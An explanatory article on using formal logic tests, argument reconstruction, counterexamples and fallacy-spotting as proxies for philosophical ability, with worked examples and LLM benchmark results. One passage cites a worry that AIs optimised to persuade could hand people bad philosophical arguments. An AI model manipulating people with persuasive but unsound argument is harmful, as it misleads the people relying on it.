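# Formal Logic, Argument Reconstruction and Other Checkable Skills as Measures of Philosophical Ability

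## What is a checkable proxy for philosophical ability?

Philosophical ability is skill at reading difficult texts, seeing what follows from what, building arguments and objections, and reaching sensible views on questions such as whether anyone has free will or what makes a life go well. Examiners can mark some of these tasks right or wrong. If a student accepts an invalid inference, competent markers will agree that this is a mistake, but they have no comparable way to mark the student's view of free will.

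A *checkable task* is one whose answers competent markers can score as right or wrong by an agreed method. A *proxy* is a measure used in place of something harder to measure directly. A logic exam is a checkable task, and it becomes a proxy when someone treats the score as a sign of how good a philosopher the student is. That is harmless if the score and the ability rise and fall together, but in philosophy it is unusually hard to find out whether they do.

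### What philosophers are supposed to be good at

The Quality Assurance Agency for Higher Education publishes the *Subject Benchmark Statement Philosophy* (2025), in which British academics describe what a philosophy graduate should be able to do. The skills it lists include interpreting texts, using terminology precisely, formulating arguments, explaining complex ideas, originality and open-mindedness. The best students are supposed to develop original and plausible lines of argument, and to have the honesty to revise firmly held convictions when they should. The statement does not require every student to study formal logic, though those who concentrate on contemporary analytic philosophy get "the opportunity" to study it at an elementary level.

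In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes one central activity more concretely. A philosopher proposes an analysis of a concept, such as that knowledge is justified true belief, and tests it on unusual cases. When the analysis conflicts with the intuitive verdict on a case, the philosopher has to revise the analysis or reject the verdict. Carlsmith notes that philosophers can differ over which resolution they finally endorse, so even a well-conducted inquiry may not end in agreement.

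Direct testing fails on *unsettled questions*, which have no agreed answer and no agreed method for reaching one, but on which arguments can still be better or worse. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2025) uses nearly the same definition for "conceptual questions" and gives an example of arguments differing in quality while the answer stays open. Alice defends utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most good overall. Bob objects that the theory runs into trouble when the amounts of good are infinite. If Alice has said that she is only discussing finite cases, Bob's objection is nearly irrelevant, whatever one thinks of utilitarianism. Experts can rate arguments on grounds like these, and their ratings can serve as a *criterion measure*, the independent measure of philosophical quality against which one compares a proxy.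 But the ratings are still judgments, and raters can disagree.

### Four skills that markers can check

Four of the skills philosophers use come closer to having an answer key.

- **Judging logical validity** means deciding whether an argument's conclusion must be true if its premises are; where it need not be, the solver can prove as much with a *countermodel*, a small formal structure in which the premises are true and the conclusion false.
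- **Argument reconstruction** means restating the argument in a text as explicit premises and a conclusion, including any *implicit premise*, one the argument needs but its author does not state.
- **Finding counterexamples** means producing a case, real or imagined, that shows a general claim or definition to be false.
- **Naming fallacies** means recognising types of argument that logicians hold to be faulty, such as concluding that all dogs are vicious because the neighbour's dog bit someone, an example from Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*.

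The word "valid" has two unrelated uses in this subject. Logical validity concerns only the link between premises and conclusion. "All philosophers are fish; Nozick was a philosopher; so Nozick was a fish" is logically valid. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* reserves "sound" for a logically valid argument whose premises are all true.

*Test validity* is a term from psychology and education. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, quotes the definition in the American professional standards for testing: "the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretations of test scores" for a proposed use. On this definition, validity belongs to a particular interpretation of the scores rather than to the test itself. Scores on a logic exam may be evidence that a student can handle first-order logic but very little evidence that the student would make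 a good philosopher. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a paper on AI benchmarks, distinguishes several kinds of validity, including content validity, which is whether the tasks cover all the important aspects of the ability, and criterion validity, which is whether scores correlate with other measures of it. A logic exam has poor content validity because it leaves out most of the British list. Its criterion validity is an empirical question that can't be settled by inspecting the exam.

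### The experience machine, four ways

Robert Nozick's experience machine shows what the skills can and cannot do. Nozick, an American philosopher, described it in 1974 and again in 1989. The machine gives its user any experiences the user likes, for life. A person inside seems to write great poems and to love and be loved, and has no memory of having plugged in. Philosophers have used the case against hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain determine how well a life goes. One version of the argument runs:

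1. If only pleasure matters, it is irrational to refuse the machine.
2. It is not irrational to refuse the machine.
3. So pleasure is not all that matters.

Call the opening line the conditional premise and the next one the refusal premise.

**Logical validity.** The claims "only pleasure matters" (H) and "refusing is irrational" (R) can be true or false in four combinations.

| H | R | Conditional premise (if H then R) | Refusal premise (not R) | Conclusion (not H) |
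|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | false | false |
| true | false | false | true | false |
| false | true | true | false | true |
| false | false | true | true | true |

Both premises are true only in the bottom row, where the conclusion is also true, so the argument has no countermodel and is logically valid. A similar argument is invalid: if only pleasure matters, refusing is irrational; pleasure is not all that matters; so refusing is not irrational. The third row is a countermodel, and it has a natural reading. If every kind of rewarding experience matters, pleasant or not, and the machine supplies them all, then pleasure is not all that matters, but refusing is still irrational.

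This result is as certain as any in philosophy, but it is modest. It shows only that hedonists must reject a premise, which they already knew.

Nozick did not write the three numbered lines of the reconstruction. His own summary, quoted in Philosophy Break's *Does Nozick’s Experience Machine Refute Hedonism?*, is that we learn that something matters to us besides experience by imagining the machine and "realizing that we would not use it". That summary does not mention rationality, and it uses "experience" where the numbered argument uses "pleasure". These differences raise the issue of *faithfulness*, meaning how well a reconstruction keeps to what the author said and meant. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, gives a similar reconstruction, in which plugging in would not be best for one, hedonism entails that it would be, and so hedonism is false. Fred Feldman, whom Bramble quotes,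 had said of roughly this reading that it was "definitely not in the text". Feldman was going by the 1974 book, where Nozick talks mostly about what people want and what matters to them. Bramble answers from the 1989 book, where Nozick says that if only the inner feel of a life counted, plugging in would be the very best life or tie for it. Bramble seems to have the stronger case about what Nozick argued, which is a separate question from whether the argument succeeds.

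**Counterexamples.** The conditional premise is a general claim about anyone who faces the machine, so one can look for cases in which it is false. For example, someone might think that only pleasure matters, but everyone's pleasure, and be able to increase the total more by staying outside and helping others. That person can rationally refuse. Nozick anticipated this and stipulated that other people can plug in too. One could also reword the premise so that it concerns only what is good for the person choosing. Feldman has a more troublesome case, a version of hedonism on which pleasure adds more to a life when the person takes it in something true. Most pleasures in the machine rest on falsehoods, so they might add less than the same pleasures outside, and a hedonist of this kind could refuse. Whether this counterexample succeeds depends on whether the view still counts as one on which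 *only* pleasure matters, and one can't settle that with a marking scheme.

**Fallacies.** Suppose somebody defends the refusal premise by pointing out that most people would refuse. A fallacy-spotter will call this an appeal to popularity, or an attempt to get an "ought" from an "is". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* makes the second objection and therefore calls the deductive version of the argument invalid, since most people value wealth but it does not follow that someone who doesn't is making a mistake. However, the inference becomes logically valid if we add the premise "whatever most reasonable people value in itself is valuable", and the fault then lies in that premise. So whether a marker records an invalid inference or a doubtful premise depends on the reconstruction. Even when the fallacy label fits, it discredits only one defence of the refusal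 premise, and the premise could still be true for some other reason.

None of the four skills can establish whether it is irrational to refuse to enter the experience machine, and surveys do not settle it either. Of the 1,642 philosophers who answered the question in the 2020 PhilPapers Survey (*Survey Results*), 77% said they would not enter and 13% said they would. But the argument depends on whether it is rational to enter, and the survey's editors, Bourget and Chalmers, concede in *Editors' thoughts* that they perhaps should have asked that.

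Even the reported choices are unreliable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study by Dan Weijers in which 84% of participants declined to enter Nozick's 1974 experience machine, but about a third of them gave reasons that ignored the terms of the story, such as a fear that the machine would break. When Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine that they were already plugged in, only 13% chose reality. His sample was small, but Weijers found a weaker effect in the same direction. He asked participants to choose for a stranger who had already spent half a lifetime in the machine, and 55% picked pleasure. Many philosophers conclude that people are mostly attached to whatever they have now.

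Bramble replies that this bias explains why people would not plug in, but the argument rests on a different intuition, that plugging in would not be *best* for someone. Critics answer that the same bias could be distorting that intuition too. Bramble then asks how it would do so, and which intuitions about well-being the critics consider unbiased. Both sides argue well, and a philosopher who made these arguments would be showing ability that an answer key would not capture.

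### Why measure this in AI systems?

AI developers have a practical reason to want an answer key for philosophical reasoning, because they cannot improve the skill without a way to measure it. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, point out that current training depends heavily on abundant data and reliable feedback, and that models are typically worse at tasks nobody can verify by experiment or proof. They want AI help with such tasks because much of the work of reducing risks from advanced AI rests on argument alone.

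Carlsmith's reason is that AI systems will have to extend human concepts to cases no human has met. For example, an AI that can predict very precisely how people will respond to its words needs some view of what counts as manipulating them, and it may not be able to explain the case to a human and ask. Carlsmith adds that ethics never provides empirical feedback. *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, an online essay, makes the same point by comparing philosophy to drawing hands. When image generators drew hands with six fingers, anyone could spot the mistake at a glance, so developers could tell whether they were fixing the problem, but they can't tell this with philosophy. The essay warns that technology may outrun the wisdom to handle it, and that people may have no defence against bad philosophical arguments from AIs that developers have optimised to persuade.

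Others are more hopeful. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* suggests that AI could make rapid progress in philosophy because the work needs no contact with the physical world, and that a machine could plausibly mimic whatever lets humans know things about philosophy. Carlsmith also expects the capability to arrive eventually and worries more about whether AIs will be disposed to use it. On that view, a good measure matters mainly because people may need competent AI philosophy sooner than it would otherwise arrive.

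### Necessary, predictive, productive

People who recommend logic or argument analysis as a measure of philosophical ability may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

The *necessary* claim is that nobody does good philosophy without these skills. Something like this must be right, because a person who cannot see that the two premises about the machine rule out hedonism cannot see why accepting them matters. It is less clear that the person needs to do this in symbols, since the British statement requires little formal logic. If the claim holds, a low score is a warning, but a high score is only weak evidence of philosophical ability. Cooper and colleagues treat inconsistency as this kind of warning. Nobody can say what probability a model should give to a philosophical thesis A, but a model that gives "A and B" a higher probability than A has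 made a mistake.

The *predictive* claim is that higher scores go with better judgment on unsettled questions, so a tester can use the score to forecast the criterion measure. A skill can be necessary without being predictive. If every philosopher in a department can follow the machine argument, testing that skill won't show which of them reasons best about the refusal premise. A score can also predict judgment even if the skill contributes nothing to that judgment, because *general ability*, whatever makes a person or model do well on many different tests, raises both the score and the criterion measure.

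We also can't assume that one checkable skill predicts another. *LogicSkills* (Rabern, Mondorf and Plank, 2026) reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 86.3% at identifying which conclusions follow from given premises but 10.0% at building countermodels, although a countermodel is what shows that a conclusion does not follow. OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 scored almost 99% on both.

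The *productive* claim is that training on checkable tasks makes someone better at philosophy. This requires *transfer*, meaning that training on one task improves performance on another. Universities rely on the productive claim when they teach logic as a guard against muddled thinking, and Carlsmith lists training in logic and mathematics among the plausible ways to improve AI's philosophy. The productive claim could be false even if the predictive claim were true. If general ability explains why logic scores correlate with philosophical ability, training a model on logic will raise its logic score without improving its judgment, and the score will become a worse predictor.

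Early results from AI training are mixed. Ryu and colleagues report that models they trained to reconstruct arguments did better on seven other critical thinking tasks than models without that training. Rabern and colleagues trained a small Llama model to translate sentences into logical notation and to build countermodels. Its translation score rose from 8.3% to about 95%, but it got no better at judging which conclusions follow. It often failed to choose an answer, and when it chose one, it was right about as often as before.

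## What do formal logic tests measure, and how well do AI systems do on them?

Answers in formal logic can be checked more reliably than those for any other skill philosophers use. Once someone has put an argument into symbols, the conclusion either follows or doesn't, and in the simpler logical languages a computer can always determine which. This makes the scores trustworthy, but it is harder to say what they measure. A model can be excellent at one elementary logical task and very bad at another, and a solver doesn't check whether the symbols accurately translate the English.

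### Three tasks and a solver

Rabern and colleagues' LogicSkills benchmark tests three skills taught in a first logic course. In the first task, a model translates a sentence into symbols, using a key to what each letter stands for. In the second, it builds a countermodel to an invalid argument given in symbols. In the third, it reads some premises and picks out whichever of six candidate conclusions must be true.

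Half of the translation and validity questions are in plain English, about people, monkeys and donkeys. The other half use nonsense words from Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky", so that a model can't rely on background knowledge.

Software generates the sentences along with their formulas, and a program called Z3 checks the answers by working out whether a set of formulas can all be true together. An argument is logically valid exactly when its premises and the denial of its conclusion cannot all be true together, so Z3 can check an argument by looking for a way to make them all true. Rabern and colleagues used only a fragment of first-order logic (the standard logic of "all", "some", "and", "or" and "not") in which a program can always determine whether such a way exists.

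One of their examples, put into words, runs: all raths are uffish; Zindle is uffish; so Zindle is a rath. Write F for "is a rath", G for "is uffish" and *a* for Zindle, and it becomes:

∀x(Fx → Gx), Ga, therefore Fa.

A countermodel has to say what objects there are, which of them are F, which are G, and which one *a* names. The answer in the paper uses two objects, 0 and 1:

F = {0}, G = {0, 1}, a = 1.

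Object 0 is the only rath, and it is uffish, so all raths are uffish. Zindle is object 1, which is also uffish, so the second premise is true. But object 1 is not a rath, so the conclusion is false. The argument has the same fault as "all cats are mammals; Rex is a mammal; so Rex is a cat".

With two objects, there are 32 ways to fill in F, G and *a*, and six of them are countermodels. Z3 therefore checks whether the model's proposed structure makes the premises true and the conclusion false, rather than comparing it with a stored answer. Logically equivalent translations also get equal credit, such as "everything that is D is not B" and "nothing is both D and B".

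Most items are much harder than the one about Zindle. A sample countermodel question in the paper has three properties, three relations and three names to assign over three objects. This allows nearly two trillion structures, too many for anyone to find a countermodel by luck. The solver has to work out what the premises rule out and build a countermodel from what remains.

The table gives scores for some of the models, using the English versions of the first two tasks.

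| Model | Translation into symbols | Judging logical validity | Countermodels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 45% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 85% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 94% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76% | 94% | 42% |
| Qwen3-32B | 85% | 97% | 89% |
| o3 | 94% | 99% | 99% |

The table is useful for showing that models with similar scores on one skill can differ widely on another. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-32B score about the same on validity, but their countermodel scores are 76 points apart. The table doesn't show how good AI is now, because even the newest of these models date from 2025. Qwen3-32B and o3 are reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering.

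Rabern and colleagues suggest that the older models may reach correct verdicts without reliably translating the premises or looking for countermodels. Their error analysis gives this some support. In 58% of the wrong answers on the validity task, the model had chosen the right conclusion but also at least one that doesn't follow. So these models were better at identifying conclusions that follow than at rejecting ones that don't, and a search for countermodels would have helped them reject those. Still, part of the gap may come from the format, since a countermodel has many entries and one wrong entry can spoil it. Nearly three quarters of the failed countermodels were properly written structures that didn't refute the argument, typically because a premise came out false.

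The nonsense words made almost no difference. Averaged over all the models, validity scores were 83.0% in English and 84.4% in the Carroll vocabulary. This is good evidence that the models were responding to the form of these sentences. The result may not carry over to subjects on which people have opinions, since *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports human-like content effects in reasoning about obligations and about what someone knows, meaning that an argument's subject matter affects the judgment of its logic.

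### Writing and checking proofs

A model can pick the right conclusion without having a good reason for it, so some tests make the model write out the whole proof. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of Language Models With Formal Proofs* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2025) introduced a set of these tests called ProofGrid. Its much longer sequel, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026), covers 15 tasks and 24 models.

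Most of the proofs use a small language that the prompt explains in full. Its rules include modus ponens, which derives q from "if p then q" and p. The problems use only letters, with no subject matter, and a program checks each step.

On the easiest proof-writing task, Claude Opus 4.5 proved 99% of 400 problems and GPT-4o proved 15%, as scored by a lenient checker. This checker repairs a missing semicolon and overlooks some mistakes, such as citing the rule for the left half of "A and B" when the proof needs the right half. Under a strict checker, Opus 4.5's score drops to 93%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's drops from 94% to 60%. Gemini once explained its proof correctly in English, but the strict checker rejected the formal version because Gemini had grouped "p and q and r" in the wrong way.

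Even when a machine can do all the marking, someone has to decide which mistakes matter. Arkoudas and Batzoglou think the lenient score better reflects the ability to find a proof, but they also take seriously the view that a model that can't follow a few plainly stated rules is failing at something more general than syntax.

Guessing can also inflate scores on proof checking. In the basic version, half of 300 proofs contain a mistake, and the model must find the first one. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94%. GPT-4o scored 23%, or 51% if it only had to label each proof correct or incorrect, which is about what random guessing would score. In a second checking task, only 53 of the 300 proofs were faulty, so a model that always answered "correct" would have scored 82% on the verdicts alone. When Arkoudas and Batzoglou counted only the faulty proofs, Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 93% to 75% and GPT-5.2 from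 84% to 64%.

The harder writing problems require an idea as well as care. In one example, five claims are arranged in a ring, and if at least one pair of neighbours has the same truth value, all five claims are true. An odd number of claims can't alternate between true and false all the way round, so two neighbours must match, and all five claims are therefore true. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 proved every problem of this type. But no model reached 40% on one family of problems that depend on counting arguments, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall score on the hard writing task, at 72%.

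The finding most relevant to philosophy is that models often wrote bad steps in their proofs, even though they rejected the same inferences when shown them on their own. A test made up of single inferences would not detect this.

These scores are from early 2026 and quickly became outdated. Around the same time, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 33.5% on *FormalProofBench* (2026), a set of graduate-level mathematics problems that require machine-checked proofs. That was the best result on the test. In November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which had been an open problem in theoretical computer science since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote about both proofs that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

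The theorem concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. Both are sums of products of the entries, but half of the products in the determinant have a minus sign. Determinants are easy to compute, but the proofs establish that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute permanents grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof.

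The leading systems can now do logic well beyond what an introductory course teaches. An elementary logic test barely distinguishes between them, though it can still identify a weak model. It could also reveal a strong model that makes elementary mistakes when it hasn't been told it is taking a logic test.

### Disputes inside the answer key

Lean and Z3 can check whether a conclusion follows from its premises once both are written in symbols. Unlike a mathematical term such as the "permanent" of a matrix, the word "if" has no agreed translation into symbols.

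Textbook logic and LogicSkills both treat "if p then q" as a *material conditional*, which is false only when p is true and q is false. But Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang (2024), in *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, point out that philosophers and linguists almost universally reject this as an account of what "if" means in English. On the material reading, "No student will fail if she studies hard" implies that every student will study hard. The reading also gets probabilities wrong. The probability of "if someone flips this fair coin, it will land heads" is one half, however unlikely the flip is, but the material conditional becomes more probable as the flip becomes less likely.

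The textbook treatment of "if" also allows some bad inferences. For example, it lets us infer from "if the match is struck, it will light" that the match will light if someone soaks it in water and then strikes it. Holliday and colleagues tested 29 models from 2023 and 2024 on dozens of inference patterns, and most of the models rejected this one, as people do. A tester using a logic textbook's answer key would have marked those correct answers wrong.

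One could respond by throwing out the material conditional and keeping the inferences that everybody accepts, with modus ponens first among them. In 1985 the philosopher Vann McGee published an apparent counterexample even to that. Holliday and colleagues retell it with basketball teams. The Lakers, the Warriors and the Celtics are the only teams that can still win a tournament. The Lakers are far ahead and the Celtics are heavy underdogs. Now consider:

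1. If the Warriors lose, then if the Lakers lose, the Celtics will win.
2. The Warriors will lose.
3. So if the Lakers lose, the Celtics will win.

The argument has the form of modus ponens. To see what is wrong with it, suppose that the chances of winning are 80% for the Lakers, 15% for the Warriors and 5% for the Celtics. The first premise is certain, because there are only three teams. The second is 85% likely. But if the Lakers lose, the Warriors are three times as likely to win as the Celtics, so the Celtics' chance is only 25%. The argument therefore goes from a certain premise and a likely one to an unlikely conclusion, which a logically valid argument should never do.

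The puzzle disappears on the material reading, because the conclusion then means only that either the Lakers or the Celtics win, which is 85% likely, the same as the second premise. But almost no specialist accepts that reading of "if" for English. A second option is to say that modus ponens works for simple sentences but can fail when the conclusion is itself a conditional. A third is to say that modus ponens never fails, and that the meaning of "if the Lakers lose" shifts between the first line and the last. Holliday and colleagues don't take sides. They note that specialists mostly agree about which inferences ordinary speakers are inclined to draw, but disagree about whether to explain the pattern as a failure of logical validity or as a shift in interpretation.

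Holliday and colleagues asked the models whether an argument of this form makes its conclusion likely. When the models had to answer immediately, those that had done best on the uncontroversial patterns all said yes. Letting them reason first helped a good deal, but most of the best ones still said yes surprisingly often. The researchers think the models had overgeneralised from simple cases of modus ponens. That is plausible, though anyone marking by the material conditional would have to give those answers full credit.

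LogicSkills also contains nested conditionals, such as a premise of the form "if Zindle will whiffle, then A only if B". But the problem matters less in a logic exam, because the examiner tells students to take the premises as given. If it is certain that the Warriors lose, the conclusion about the Celtics looks fine. The problem arises when a premise is only probable, and the premises of philosophical arguments are rarely more than probable.

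The words "must" and "might" cause similar problems. Suppose you know that your dog Fido is either indoors or in the garden, but not which. It seems true that either he is indoors or he must be in the garden. It also seems false that he must be in the garden, since he might be indoors. It doesn't follow that he is indoors, although the argument looks like "p or q; not q; so p", which is as secure as any inference in logic.

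Many models accepted the argument about Fido. When Holliday and colleagues replaced "it is not the case that he must be" with "he might not be", many of the same models rejected the argument, even though they treated the two phrases as equivalent elsewhere. Those answers can't all be correct, whichever theory of "must" is right, so a consistency check can find mistakes even where the answer key is disputed.

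A later benchmark, *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), applies a similar check to words for probability. It reports accuracy gaps of up to 64 percentage points between questions that have the same meaning but are phrased with or without a negation. Only nine of the 29 models beat a random baseline, which the paper attributes to a fixed preference for one answer.

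### Arguments in ordinary prose

Models that score high on logic also tend to score high on other measures. In the study by Holliday and colleagues, scores on the uncontroversial patterns correlated at 0.85 with scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and at 0.81 with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. We would expect these correlations if general ability drives all three, so they give little reason to think that logic in particular makes a model good at reading philosophy.

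The sentences in LogicSkills are also unlike philosophical prose. They come from a small stock of grammatical patterns, the model gets a key to the symbols, and a typical translation item has three or four predicates and one or two names. Rabern and colleagues say openly that they left out "must" and "might", along with many of the difficulties of natural language. An old argument about free will shows what difference that makes:

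If God knows that you will lie tomorrow, you must lie tomorrow. God does know it. So you must lie tomorrow, and you are not free to tell the truth.

The first sentence has two readings. It could mean that the following *must* be true: if God knows that you will lie, you will lie. That is hard to deny, because nobody can know something false. But on this reading the conclusion doesn't follow, as a countermodel with two possible situations shows. In the actual one, you lie and God knows that you will. In the other, you tell the truth and God knows that instead. The premises are true, but the conclusion that you must lie is false, because you tell the truth in the second situation.

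The sentence could also mean that if God knows that you will lie, then your lying is itself unavoidable. On this reading, the argument is an ordinary case of modus ponens and is valid. But the premise is no longer obvious, and someone who believes in both free will and divine foreknowledge will reject it.

Separating the two readings is a philosophical achievement, and the kind people hope for when they recommend logic to philosophers. A good score on validity and countermodel questions is decent evidence that a person or model could assess each reading once someone had written it out. It is weaker evidence that they would notice the ambiguity, because test writers remove ambiguities in advance.

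Knowing some logic can even lead a reader to reject a good argument. There is nothing wrong with the argument "A is to the left of B, so B is to the right of A", but it is not logically valid in the strict sense that Holliday and colleagues use, because it depends on what "left" and "right" mean. If each relation is replaced with a letter, a countermodel is easy to build. But a countermodel refutes an argument in prose only if the symbols capture everything the argument relies on. For this reason, the philosopher Gerald Massey argued that we have no general method for proving ordinary arguments invalid.

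Knowing that an argument is logically valid doesn't settle what to believe, as the philosopher Gilbert Harman stressed. Someone who grants that the second version of the foreknowledge argument is valid can accept that nobody is free, deny that God knows the future, or deny that knowledge makes an action unavoidable. All three responses are consistent with the argument's validity, so a solver would pass each of them.

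## Can the reconstruction of an argument from a text be marked right or wrong?

Separating the two readings of the argument about God's foreknowledge was a small example of argument reconstruction, which philosophers do whenever they explain what an author's argument is. Markers can confidently identify some mistakes, such as leaving out a premise that the author plainly states or presenting an objection as the author's own view. But two competent readers can reconstruct the same paragraph differently and about equally well, and a marker whose answer key contains only one version will mark the other wrong.

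### From a paragraph to numbered premises

In *Analysing practical argumentation*, Brun and Betz (2016) demonstrate the method on a passage from Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation*. Singer says that psychology researchers who experiment on animals face a dilemma. Either the animal is like us or it isn't. If it isn't, they have no reason to do the experiment. If it is, they ought not to do to it what we would consider outrageous if done to one of us.

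The reader usually starts by looking for the conclusion. Words like "therefore" help but are unreliable, so Brun and Betz advise first sketching the argument in one's own words and then asking what each sentence contributes. Singer's passage doesn't state a conclusion. Because Singer opposes such experiments in the book and dilemmas have a familiar form, Brun and Betz supply the conclusion that either there is no reason to perform the experiment or we ought not to perform it.

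Next, the reader separates the premises from the rhetoric, dropping Singer's remark that the dilemma is especially acute in psychology. This leaves the claim that the animal either is or isn't like us, and two "if" sentences about what follows in each case.

These premises have to be worded clearly enough to evaluate. "Like us" could mean that the animal's mind works enough like ours for the experiment to be informative, or that the animal can suffer as we do. If the meaning changes between premises, the argument fails, because an animal could be like us in the first way and not in the second. Brun and Betz assume that the meaning stays the same.

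The next step is to add the implicit premises. Brun and Betz use the economist John Harsanyi's attack on John Rawls's use of the maximin principle, a rule for choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. In Harsanyi's example, someone living in New York can have a tedious job there or an excellent one in Chicago. Flying to Chicago carries a tiny risk of dying in a crash, so under maximin they should take the tedious job, which Harsanyi considers absurd. The argument needs the premise that a poor job is much better than death, but Harsanyi never states it. Since he is trying to show what follows from Rawls's principle, the added premise has to be one that Rawls would accept in this situation, whether or not Harsanyi would.

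Readers who follow the *principle of charity* presume that the argument is a good one, and choose the stronger of two readings if both fit the text equally well. This prevents critics from refuting an argument nobody made. But charity conflicts with accuracy, since every premise a reader adds to rescue an argument takes the reconstruction further from what the author wrote. Sometimes the reader should conclude that the author gave a bad argument. Brun and Betz don't think any formal procedure can settle this trade-off, and they say that more than one resolution is often plausible.

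Finally, the reader checks whether the conclusion follows and whether each line has some basis in the text or its context. If either check fails, the reader usually has to go back and change an earlier decision.

A second reconstruction of Singer's passage shows how much these steps leave to judgment. In the version in *DeepA2* (Betz and Richardson, 2021), the experiment is wrong if the animal is not like us and wrong if it is, so it is wrong. This version is neater and gives Singer a conclusion worth arguing for. However, Singer said only that there would be *no reason* for the experiment if the animal were not like us, and an act can be pointless without being wrong. One could defend the change by adding the premise that it is wrong to harm an animal for no reason, which Singer surely believes. Betz co-authored both versions, and it is hard to say which one a marker should prefer.

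### Why logical validity is cheap

Logical validity is the easiest part of a reconstruction to check, and it's also the easiest to fake. Take any premises P₁, …, Pₙ and any conclusion C, and add one more premise:

(P₁ and … and Pₙ) → C.

We can make any argument logically valid by adding the premise that if its other premises are true, its conclusion is true. The conclusion then follows by modus ponens, however bad the original argument was. For example, "Nozick was a philosopher, so Nozick was a fish" becomes valid once we add the premise that if Nozick was a philosopher, he was a fish.

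Adding the new premise gives no further reason to believe the conclusion. If the original premises are true, the new one is true exactly when the conclusion is. Anyone who accepted the original premises but doubted the conclusion will therefore doubt the new premise just as much.

Brun and Betz call the added premise the "logical minimum" and treat it as a first candidate. Sometimes it is all the author had in mind. *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (Feng and Hunter, 2026) uses the example of someone who says you should take an umbrella because the weather report predicts rain. Adding "if the report predicts rain, you should take an umbrella" completes the argument, and few people would ask for a further premise.

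In Harsanyi's case the minimal premise is too weak. It is that if the worst outcome in New York is much better than the worst in Chicago, then maximin requires choosing New York. This is true, but it covers only these two jobs, and maximin is supposed to be a rule for choices in general. Brun and Betz therefore use the general rule as the premise. The general rule is also more useful to a critic, who can test it on other cases.

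Language models can write linking premises on request. Feng and Hunter had DeepSeek V3.2 produce two chains of reasoning from each premise, one leading to a given claim and the other to its denial or to something neutral. In a later paper, *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs* (2026), they told the model whether a premise supported or contradicted a claim and asked for the missing steps. This is a sensible way to fill gaps when human experts have already decided how the two sentences are related. But because a model can link the same premise to different conclusions, its success in connecting a premise to a conclusion is very weak evidence that the premise supports it.

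### An engine with a solver and a judge

Since validity is so easy to obtain, an automatic system needs some other check on its reconstructions. GAAR, the engine that Ryu and colleagues built to produce their training data, combines a solver with a language model that judges faithfulness. It works in six stages:

1. A model looks for fallacies in the argument.
2. A model writes out the premises and conclusion, including implicit premises.
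3. A model translates them into first-order logic.
4. A solver checks whether the conclusion follows and deletes any premise that no proof of it uses.
5. A model translates the formulas back into English.
6. A judge model decides whether the result is accurate, complete and parsimonious.

A reconstruction is *accurate* if its premises and conclusion don't misstate what the author said, *complete* if no essential premise is missing, and *parsimonious* if it has no unnecessary premises. If the solver or the judge rejects a reconstruction, the engine returns to the second stage with an explanation of what went wrong.

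Most everyday arguments aren't meant to be logically valid, so GAAR's engine openly adds a connecting premise to make arguments from evidence, analogy or the best explanation valid. Telling good reconstructions from bad ones therefore depends mostly on the faithfulness judge.

Ryu and colleagues illustrate GAAR with a short argument about abortion. Its premises are that we allow contraception and that abortion is in effect no different, since it too prevents the development of a potential human being. Its conclusion is that we should allow abortion as well. GAAR's first attempt relied on the general principle that if two practices both prevent the development of a potential human being, and we allow one, we should allow the other. The solver found the argument logically valid, but the judge rejected it. The principle was too general, because it would also cover abstinence, and the translation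 into logic had blurred the difference between "we allow" and "we should allow".

The second attempt passed. Its claims were that contraception and abortion are relevantly similar because both prevent a potential human being from developing, and that if they are similar in this way and we allow contraception, we should allow abortion.

The judge was right about "should", but the complaint about generality is more debatable. The general principle is easy to attack, because forced sterilisation also prevents potential human beings from developing, and allowing contraception doesn't commit us to allowing forced sterilisation. The narrower premise escapes this objection only because it mentions nothing except contraception and abortion. That makes it little more than the logical minimum, and it doesn't explain why the similarity matters. Brun and Betz chose the general premise in Harsanyi's case,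 and someone following their example could reasonably have preferred GAAR's first attempt, with the conclusion corrected.

Ryu and colleagues measured quality by having a model choose the more faithful of two reconstructions. The table shows how often several alternatives beat GAAR, excluding ties. A method exactly as faithful as GAAR would win half the time.

| Method | Logically valid | Faithfulness comparisons won against GAAR |
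|---|---|---|
| AAR, an earlier engine | 100% | 21.4% |
| GAAR without its faithfulness criteria | 100% | 25.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, prompted directly | 40.8% | 26.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning, prompted directly | 60.8% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, prompted directly | 80.8% | 48.8% |

Ranking these methods by validity would put AAR first, although it was the least faithful. About one in five of GPT-5.2's reconstructions were invalid, yet it scored almost the same as GAAR on faithfulness. AAR and GAAR's perfect validity scores are also unimpressive, because both methods keep revising until the solver accepts the result.

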